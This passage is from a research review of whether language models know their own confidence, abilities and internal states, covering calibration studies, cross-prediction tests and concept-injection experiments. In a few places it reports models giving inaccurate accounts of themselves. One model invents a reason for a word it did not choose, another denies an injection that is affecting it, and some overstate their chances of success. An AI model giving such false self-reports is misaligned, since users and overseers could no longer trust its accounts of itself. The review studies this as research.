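A model's stated confidence might also be unreliable because the model has not yet done the work that would reveal a problem. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. The later ratings were usually better, with the largest improvement in mathematics. The confidence that five open models stated before answering had an average AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.61, depending on the subject.

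Kale also trained linear probes on the hidden states at both points. The table shows how much better the best probes did than stated confidence.

| Subject | AUROC gain before answering | AUROC gain after answering | ECE reduction before | ECE reduction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Logic | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

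Part of the probes' lead may come from their training on about 1,000 marked answers in each subject, while the models stated their confidence without such feedback.

The study's main method, future confidence distillation, tries to predict the later judgement from the earlier hidden state. A probe trained on the hidden states after answering first gives each training question a probability t of being right. A second predictor then learns to produce an estimate ĉ from the hidden state before answering:

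loss = Σ (ĉ − t)²

The target t can be more informative than a correctness label. A lucky guess might get a t of 0.55, while its label would only mark it as right. On factual questions, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.696 before the model answered and 0.756 afterwards, while the distilled predictor reached 0.731 before the answer. In mathematics, the probe had 0.634 before and 0.668 afterwards, and the distilled predictor had 0.652. Some of the information that seemed to appear only after answering was therefore available earlier, but training on correctness labels had not enabled the probe to use it. The distilled predictors did much worse when Kale tested them on a different subject.

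### Acting on a self-assessment

Even a model that states its confidence well may not act on it. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models whose confidence ratings were related to their accuracy, and found that the models did not consistently reason for longer about problems they had rated as uncertain.

Cao and colleagues therefore built a metacognitive harness, a program outside the model that uses its ratings to control how often it tries a problem:

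1. The model rates its chance of success without starting on the problem.
2. It solves the problem and rates its answer.
3. A small classifier uses both ratings to decide whether to trust the answer and stop, or to retry.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate step chooses one without seeing the ratings.

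The researchers fitted the classifier to 100 marked problems. On 1,859 other questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, the harness raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 48.3% to 56.9%, using an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and combining them reached 53.7% and cost nearly twice as much as the harness.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the ratings. In a smaller test of 100 questions, accuracy was 44.0% with one attempt, 45.7% with randomly assigned retries and 47.0% with the harness. The harness and the random version used the same number of attempts. These differences are too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

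The harness also depends on the model rating its first answer low. On problems where Sonnet did so, accuracy rose from 16% to 42%, but where it rated the answer high, accuracy fell from 67% to 64%. Sonnet was the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all the researchers' checks, so the method may work less well with other models.

### Rewards for guessing

Models may also fail to express their uncertainty because developers train and test them in ways that favour giving an answer over admitting ignorance. Ruscio and Thompson trace this to next-token training, which penalises a model unless it gives the correct token a probability of 1. They infer that training always pushes models towards certainty.

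That inference goes too far. Suppose that, after the same words, 60% of texts continue with "Indian" and 40% with "Pacific". If the model gives "Indian" a probability of p, its average loss is:

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when p is 0.6, so training rewards the model for dividing its probability correctly. But it does little to make the model write "I'm not sure", because people who write about ocean trenches usually know where the trenches are.

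Scoring can discourage doubt more directly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and declining is better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that scoring without a penalty encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge therefore penalises wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

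hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. In October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The rate can also change much faster than knowledge does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models, while accuracy rose only modestly.

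These figures measure how often a model guesses, which depends on its willingness to answer as well as its ability to recognise its errors. For example, two models might each get 50 of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all. One declines 90 questions at random. The other declines only 20, all of which it would have got wrong, so it is better at recognising its errors even though it answers more questions.

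| Imaginary model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at random | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% |
| Declines only questions it would get wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The model with no self-knowledge has a much lower rate. Among real models, the lowest rate on one version of the Artificial Analysis results page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights. A small model can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it doesn't answer correctly, whether or not it can tell which answers it knows.

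Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate is more impressive because the model also had the highest overall AA-Omniscience score, which it could not have achieved by refusing every question. But this doesn't show that it judges its answers better than GPT-6.2 Astra does. To find out, a tester would need to have both models answer every question and rate their confidence, then compare how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones.

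### Expressing the uncertainty a model has

A model that declines uncertain questions also withholds some correct answers, even when its confidence signal is useful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining uncertain questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they found in earlier studies of factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28%.

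They propose that models should instead give uncertain answers and say how uncertain they are. Their goal, faithful uncertainty, is for a model's words to match its intrinsic uncertainty, the likelihood that it would give a conflicting answer if asked again. If a model says "Indian" in 60 of 100 attempts and "Pacific" in the other 40, it should offer "Indian" as a tentative answer. If it wrongly says "Pacific" every time, a faithful reply would state that wrong answer with confidence.

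Yona and colleagues consider this goal achievable because it requires the model to match its own state, not the outside world. Yax and colleagues' results support this view, since trained judges could still estimate output consistency on unfamiliar topics. But a model could learn to imitate the right behaviour, for example by hedging whenever it sees a rare name. Training examples can also go out of date, because "I don't know" becomes the wrong reply once the model learns the fact.

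Some confident errors call for better retrieval rather than more facts. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors on questions that the same models could answer when the prompt was different, as with the Java Trench. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helped models recall facts they had already stored. Yona and colleagues' view that more knowledge is the only remedy for the remaining confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes", therefore seems too strong.

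### What remains for a new architecture

Closing the gap between a model's internal signals and its words does not seem to require a component that reads stored knowledge. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3-8B to state better-calibrated confidence without changing its architecture. Before training, the model gave high confidence to right answers and many wrong ones. After training, it gave many of those wrong answers low confidence, mainly because its late layers had changed how they turned hidden states into ratings.

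Adding a new component would not in itself solve this problem, because its judgement would still have to influence the answer. The confidence monitor in Xie's simulated animal had almost no effect on the animal's decisions until he connected it to them. Even a perfect monitor would not stop a model from guessing if its developers kept rewarding guesses. A built-in connection from the middle layers to the output might help, as Ruscio and Thompson's bypass suggests, but it could carry an ordinary signal from the hidden states, the h in g(h), rather than a description of stored knowledge.

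A new design is most likely to help with errors like the one about the Java Trench, where the model has stored the right answer but confidently gives another. A component that searched the model's knowledge for competing answers might find "Indian Ocean" and prompt the model to reconsider. The component would still need a way to decide which answer was right, and it could not help if the model had learned only the false one.

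## Tests that compare a model with outside observers

A model's internal signals are most worth connecting to its words if they contain information that an outsider could not work out as easily. If a second model can predict the first model's mistakes as well as the first can, a user could ask the second model instead. Researchers therefore test for such privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it.

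### The logic of cross-prediction

In a cross-prediction test, models A and B both predict what A will do. B gets the same question as A and, in stricter designs, learns from the same record of A's past behaviour. If A still predicts more accurately, it may have information about itself that B lacks.

The comparison can suggest self-knowledge that a model lacks or miss self-knowledge that it has. Suppose model A gives one-word answers to 100 questions. Model A and model B, which comes from a different company, then each predict A's answers by answering the questions themselves. A repeats its earlier answer 90 times, and B gives the same answer as A 60 times. A leads by 30 percentage points, although neither model has examined anything about A. The table gives other invented cases.

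| Invented case | A predicting A | B predicting A |
|---|---|---|
| Both just answer the question, and B is unlike A | 90% | 60% |
| Both just answer the question, and B is nearly a copy of A | 90% | 88% |
| A has no private information, but B often misreads the questions | 70% | 50% |
| Private information raises A from 50% to 60%, but B reasons better | 60% | 65% |

Using a near-copy of a model as the outside observer can hide the model's privileged access to its own state, even though a near-copy seems to be the fairest comparison. If both models can introspect, the copy can correctly judge the original's state by examining its own, because the two states are almost the same.

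### Training models to predict themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) recorded how models responded to ordinary prompts and then fine-tuned each model to predict properties of its own responses. A typical question asks the model for the second character of the response it would give. If the model would say "Indian", the correct prediction is "n". For comparison, the study also fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model's responses.

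Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the result can't be due to one of them being the better predictor overall. More training data did not improve the predictions, so the training may have brought out an ability the models already had.

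Binder and colleagues also took a model trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to respond differently to ordinary prompts. Its predictions moved towards the new behaviour, even though it had no further training in self-prediction. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have been outdated. This test resembles the knowledge-change test described earlier, but it changes the model's behaviour instead of its knowledge.

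Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the response internally and then reading off the requested property. A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online summary of the study, objected that this hardly counts as introspection because the hypothetical question nearly rephrases the original. The commenter compared the setup to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset, where the two linear models may agree with each other best without linear regression being introspective.

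The objection explains the lead over another model. It can also explain the changed predictions, since a model that reruns its own computation will change its predictions whenever its behaviour changes. Whether this counts as privileged access depends on the definition, because B can't easily run A's computation, but A can run it without representing itself. The method worked on simple properties of short responses, but not on more complex tasks or tasks unlike those in training.

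### Controlling for similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took similarity into account and did no fine-tuning. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights on pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

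direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The direct preference is the difference between the two sentences' log-probabilities, so if these are −12 and −15, the preference is 3. The prompted measure came from asking the model which sentence was better English and comparing the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted judgements should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. The match should also be closer than the similarity between the two models would predict. To test this, the researchers included versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed only in their random starting weights.

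The models did well by both measures, but on the 294 sentence pairs on which they disagreed, the correlation between a model's prompted judgements and its own probabilities was at most 0.25. The judgements matched the probabilities of near-identical models about as well, and the correlation was only about 0.03 lower for unrelated models. After adjusting for how similar the models were, Song and colleagues found no additional correlation when the judgements and probabilities came from the same model. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree.

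This control is so strict that it could miss real access. Suppose a model's judgements are noisy readings of its own probabilities and correlate with them at 0.25. If a near-copy's probabilities correlate with the model's at 0.96, the judgements should correlate with the copy's probabilities at 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24. The gap of 0.01 would be very hard to detect, and the adjustment would remove it because it follows entirely from similarity. The low correlation within each model is more informative, because it shows that the models' explicit judgements reflected little of the information in their own probabilities, whatever access they had.

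### The dispute over temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss two kinds of self-report by Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They attribute this account to imitation of human writers. The second kind is the temperature reports mentioned earlier, which they count as a minimal form of introspection because Gemini could sometimes infer the setting correctly from its own text.

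Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection, as they define it, must give information about an internal state more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their analogy, a person wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. They can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but not by introspection.

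Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judge their own sampling temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, other models judged the same sentences. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and neither did better than chance.

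These results are good evidence that the models were judging style. They are weaker evidence about introspection in general, because the temperature is applied only after the model has calculated its scores, so no hidden state contains it directly. A model could still detect the temperature by comparing the tokens in its text with its own scores for them. In the earlier example, where two tokens score 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance of picking the higher-scoring one from 88% to 62%. An outsider with different scores would find such a change harder to detect. The models apparently did not use this method, but nothing in their training would have taught them to.

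### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues report that, without fine-tuning, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Their set of tests, Introspect-Bench, includes the word-prediction and prompt-identification tasks described earlier. It also asks models to predict their decision on an ethical dilemma and to write clues from which a fresh copy can guess a secret word. The models must make their predictions without first writing out their reasoning.

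Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they choose outputs. But they compare each model with the average of the others, which is easy to beat. If a model scores 60% on itself and three outsiders score 62%, 55% and 30% on it, the model beats their average of 49% but not the best of them. They also don't control for how similar the outsiders are to the model. They chose open-ended tasks on which models give different replies, but that widens the gap between a model and outsiders even if the model only repeats its usual answer.

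The ethical dilemmas are a more interesting test because a model's considered decision can differ from its immediate one. The researchers asked GPT 5.2 for its immediate choice, then a prediction of what it would choose after careful reasoning, and then the reasoned choice itself. The prediction was closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate choice was, so the model was not just repeating its first answer. However, another model might also have guessed how careful reasoning would change the choice.

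One possible mechanism appeared in Qwen3-32B, where attention in one late layer was more spread out when the model predicted its reasoned choice than when it chose immediately. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate choice reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two. But the prompt asking for a prediction was longer, so attention may have spread out simply because there was more text.

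### Looking for a shared cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looks for evidence inside the model instead of comparing it with an observer. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden preferences for five attributes, which gave every product a score:

score = Σ weight(i) × position(i)

Here position(i) runs from 0 at the bottom of an attribute's range to 1 at the top. Suppose a character choosing a washing machine cares about only two attributes, noise (weight −100) and capacity (weight 50). A machine at 0.2 for noise and 0.4 for capacity scores 0. One at 0.6 for noise and 0.8 for capacity scores −20, so the character should prefer the first machine. The model saw only the characters' choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked it to state the weights in a separate conversation.

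The model learned to choose correctly well before it learned to report its preferences accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences revealed by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its preferences. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report accurately. By the end of training, the 4B and 8B models' reports were negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

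The model's knowledge of the preferences moved to earlier layers as its reports improved. The researchers suggest that later layers can then use this knowledge to form a report. In support of this, a 14B model reported much more accurately when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers instead of all 40.

They also measured which parts of the added weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In 32 pairs of adapters, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. When they kept only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same effect. These results are good evidence that accurate reports and choices share a cause, though the two groups' similarity scores overlap too much to identify every accurate reporter.

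A shared cause does not make the model's access to its preferences privileged. The researchers inferred those preferences from just 16 choices for each character, and they averaged 24 self-reports to get the preferences the model reported. An outsider could therefore learn the same thing by watching the model choose, with no obvious extra effort.

### The Delegate Game

Self-reports can imitate human descriptions, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models act on self-knowledge. The design borrows from research in which animals can decline difficult trials. A model first answers 50 questions alongside a simulated teammate and sees how often the teammate is right. It then receives new questions and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A separate test shows which questions the model can answer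 by itself.

A model could play well by delegating questions that look hard, so Ackerman adjusted the results for surface features of the questions and an estimate of their objective difficulty, which stand in for an outside observer. After this adjustment, many of the 17 models' decisions still correlated with their own knowledge, more strongly in newer models. The highest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5. Models also relied heavily on how hard a question looked, sometimes instead of any internal signal.

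*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same game, examines the effect of question format. Eight of 11 models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. To separate the subject from the format, the researchers rewrote the science questions as short-answer questions and the factual ones as multiple choice. Several models that had not improved by delegating on the factual questions now did, while far fewer improved on the science questions. Seeing the options may let a model recognise an answer it could not recall.

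But a gain in accuracy also depends on how readily a model delegates and whether it changes its answers between tests. GPT-4o, for example, lost points by delegating too rarely, and Claude 3 Haiku by delegating too often. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between answering a question in the game and having answered it correctly in the separate test. The formats differed much less on this measure, and most models did better than chance on all of them. The highest score was 0.32. A model would get that score if it could answer 50 of 100 questions, attempted 33 of those and delegated 33 of the others.

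Ackerman's second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing the answer, and asks for a different one. A model that can predict its answer can avoid repeating it. In the comparison prompts, the model is told only that its previous response was lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that random guessing, added randomness or picking implausible options could not explain. Models that did well at this game were not necessarily good at delegating.

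### Identity and capability

*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which leading models often didn't know even their own name or general level of ability. Without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that usually tell a chatbot its name, Claude and OpenAI models identified their family but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus.

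Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Variengien let models search the web and run code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came after models worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released later.

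Variengien suggests that models learn about themselves mainly from texts about older models, not from their own performance in training. This would explain why they know which model family they belong to but underestimate their abilities. Other errors may also come from models' reputations. When models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) were asked who had written a text, they mostly named GPT or Claude, even when they had written it themselves. Their reasoning often linked those families with high-quality writing. Models confuse their own names less often. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

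*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports the opposite error, with models overestimating their chance of success on particular tasks. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may rank itself too low among other models and still overestimate its chance of solving a particular problem. The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimates, so poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

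### Why the results differ

The following table compares the main studies that tested models against an outside standard.

| Work | What the model judged | Outside standard | Trained for the task? | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of its short responses | A different model trained on the same responses | Yes | Clear |
| Song and colleagues | Sentences and next words | Other models, including near-copies | No | None found |
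| Song and colleagues | Its temperature | Other models reading the same text | No | None found |
| Naphade and colleagues | Its words, choices and prompts | Average of other models | No | Modest |
| Ackerman | Whether it could answer | Surface features and estimated difficulty | No | Weak to moderate |

The results differ partly because the models had to judge different things. A model can predict its own response by starting to produce it, which gives it an advantage over any outsider that works differently. It can't work out its temperature or version number this way, because it doesn't calculate either of them when it answers a question. So success at predicting responses is no reason to trust a model's account of what it is.

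The choice of comparison model also matters. The two studies that found a clear or modest advantage over other models compared each model with ones that could be quite different from it. The study that used near-copies found no advantage. No experiment here used both near-copies and training in self-prediction, so it is unclear how much of the advantage Binder and colleagues found would remain if the comparison model were a near-copy.

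In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained models' own current behaviour better than that of the models they had learned from. This happened only while the explanations used in training stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour. The result suggests that self-descriptions can become linked to a model's behaviour even when the training data describe another model. In cross-prediction, a model B that learns to predict A may likewise partly predict itself, which would lower its score and exaggerate A's advantage. By contrast, when Kim and Moon trained vision-language models on another model's results, the trained models' predictions moved towards the other model's accuracy.

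## Tests that alter a model's activations

A model may predict its own answers better than outsiders can simply because it produces them in its own way. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's hidden states and testing whether it reports the change. They then know the correct report, which an outsider who reads only the question cannot work out.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey makes this change by concept injection, which starts with a vector that represents a concept such as dust. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt about other words:

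v(dust) = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the request for information. He then added the vector to the model's hidden states while it processed a different prompt:

h′ = h + α v(dust)

The number α sets the injection strength. Lindsey added the vector at a single layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He injected nothing on control trials.

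Control trials are needed because a model that always answers "yes" would flag every injection. A "yes" on a control trial counts as a false alarm. A reply counted as a hit only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the injection before using the concept's word, and stayed coherent. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies.

These rules follow from Lindsey's four conditions for introspective awareness, described earlier. Naming the concept tests accuracy, and comparing trials with and without the vector tests whether the report depends on the state. The rule about word order stops the model from inferring the injection from its own text. A correct "yes" is indirect evidence for the remaining condition, because a vector for dust makes a model more likely to write "dust" but has no obvious connection to the answer "yes".

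### Results for Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, with hits on about 20% of injection trials and no false alarms in 100 control trials. If every other reply counts as a "no", the AUROC is 0.60. The 20% figure is for the best combination of layer and injection strength that Lindsey tried, and that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Even at intermediate strengths, it could deny an injection that was clearly affecting it. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models' descriptions of what an injection feels like may be invented, since the experiment can check only whether a model detects the injection and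 identifies the concept.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" replies. The model might also claim to detect an injection only because this lets it talk about the concept, so he told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. But when he left out the explanation of the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness.

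Later experiments found higher detection rates in open models. According to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%, with no false alarms. These figures are not directly comparable with Claude's 20%, which counted only cases where the model also named the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on different mechanisms. A model may name the concept correctly only because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept in any reply.

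### Telling thoughts from text and accidents from intentions

Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, to test whether the injection made the model misread its input. All the models did well above chance at both repeating the sentence and naming the concept, so the injection had not overwritten the text.

Lindsey also looked for introspection that is useful in ordinary conversation. Users can write part of a chat model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

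In another version, he injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the prefilled word. Opus 4 and 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and in some replies Opus 4.1 made up a reason for having chosen it. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word had no similar effect. The models therefore seem to compare the word with something they represented earlier, rather than only working out from scratch what they would have said.

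This effect was strongest in the layers slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect itself.

### The circuit behind detection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts, using 500 concepts. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, each respond weakly to changes in particular directions. Together they suppress a smaller set of gate features in later layers, which otherwise push the model to answer "no".

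An invented example with one gate and two carriers shows how this could work. If s is how far an injection moves the hidden state along some direction, the carriers respond to opposite sides:

a₁ = max(0, s) and a₂ = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 3 − a₁ − a₂)

Without an injection, the gate has a value of 3 and the model's answer is no. A push of 2 in either direction lowers the gate to 1, and a push of 3 switches it off. The main gate in Gemma is also most active without an injection and weakens when the researchers push the hidden state in either direction.

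Interventions support this account. Returning the top gates to their normal activity during injections reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection led the model to report one up to 25.1% of the time. Returning the evidence carriers to normal roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors point in a direction that favours "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment on Mistral 22B in which injections favoured "yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was about the injection. This explanation fits Gemma less well. If one direction produced the "yes", reversing a vector should cancel the effect. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between their vectors, once in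 each direction. Gemma detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs.

The circuit seems to develop during chat training, whereas Gemma 2 already had its features for known and unknown names before that stage. Without chat training, Gemma 3 reported injections on about 40% of injection trials and 42% of control trials, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. To find out which part of chat training matters, the researchers retrained an early chat version of OLMo in different ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

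| Training added to OLMo | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |
| Imitating the better replies only | −13.5 points |

The comparison between replies therefore matters, but it is unclear why it should make a model sensitive to injections, which never happen in training.

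Chat training also hides part of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that causes Gemma to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to add to the model's activations at all times. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms, and helped even when the injection was made in a later layer than the one where the vector was added. They conclude that the vector mostly makes Gemma more likely to report what its existing circuit detects.

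### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. Models store the results of processing earlier tokens for attention to use later, so the model could detect the injection only through these stored results.

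The researchers measured the probability of "yes" instead of sampling replies. With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. They added a document that explained how a model could use its earlier hidden states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. With this document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

The researchers tried 24 prompts, and the odd pattern across them casts doubt on the idea that the model introspects better once it knows how. The table gives the average of the model's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one, so chance is 50%.

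| What the prompt described | Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A concept injected into activations | None | 50% |
| A concept injected into activations | Document on introspection | 70% |
| A change to the weights (false) | Document on introspection | 84% |
| A concept made "more salient" in some way | None | 68% |
| A concept made "more salient" in some way | Meaningless filler | 84% |

A false description worked better than the true one, and filler text could help as much as an explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. The prompt evidently affects whether the signal reaches the answer, but this effect doesn't come mainly from teaching the model about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that a technical description may trigger a trained tendency to deny having internal states.

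The signal was much clearer inside the network. The researchers applied the step that produces token probabilities to earlier layers. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Like the uncertainty signals discussed earlier, this signal mostly doesn't appear in what the model writes.

Some of the shift may reflect general uncertainty. Injections hardly changed answers to plain factual questions but moved answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Asking the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine provides better evidence. With the best prompt, its late layers gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for perfect identification. They identified "programming" almost every time but never identified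 "cats" or "bread". Random noise could not produce this result, but the injected concept may persist in the stored states without the model representing that it was injected.

### Predicting labels made from hidden states

Concept injection creates states that a model would never meet in normal use. Neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and learn to control it, suggests a test that leaves the model's states alone. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted it as follows:

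1. Give the model a sentence, such as a person's account of something they did, and average its hidden states over the tokens.
2. Measure how far this average lies along a chosen direction w, and turn the result into a label of 0 or 1.
3. Show the model many sentences with their labels.
4. Give it a new sentence and ask for the label.

If a sentence produces an average hidden state of (2, 1) and w is (1, −1), the score is their dot product, 2 − 1 = 1. This is above a cut-off of 0, so the label is 1. The model is never given w, so it has to learn from the examples which aspect of its activity the labels describe.

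Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best when w separated moral from immoral behaviour. It also did fairly well when w was a principal component, one of the directions along which its hidden states vary most, and it did better with the first few components than with later ones. The model did much worse than an ideal observer with full access to the hidden states, and Li and colleagues conclude that it can monitor a small part of its activity.

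The test's weakness is that a sentence's meaning largely determines the hidden states it produces. If the sentences labelled 1 describe cruelty, a model could label the next cruel sentence 1 based on its meaning, without monitoring its own hidden states.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that a test of introspection must require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that cues in the input are not enough to solve the test. Second-order computation includes, for example, detecting that a normal representation has been manipulated. Privileged access alone is not enough, because everything a language model does uses its hidden states. A model uses its own representation of a review to judge whether the review is positive, for instance, and this is not considered introspection.

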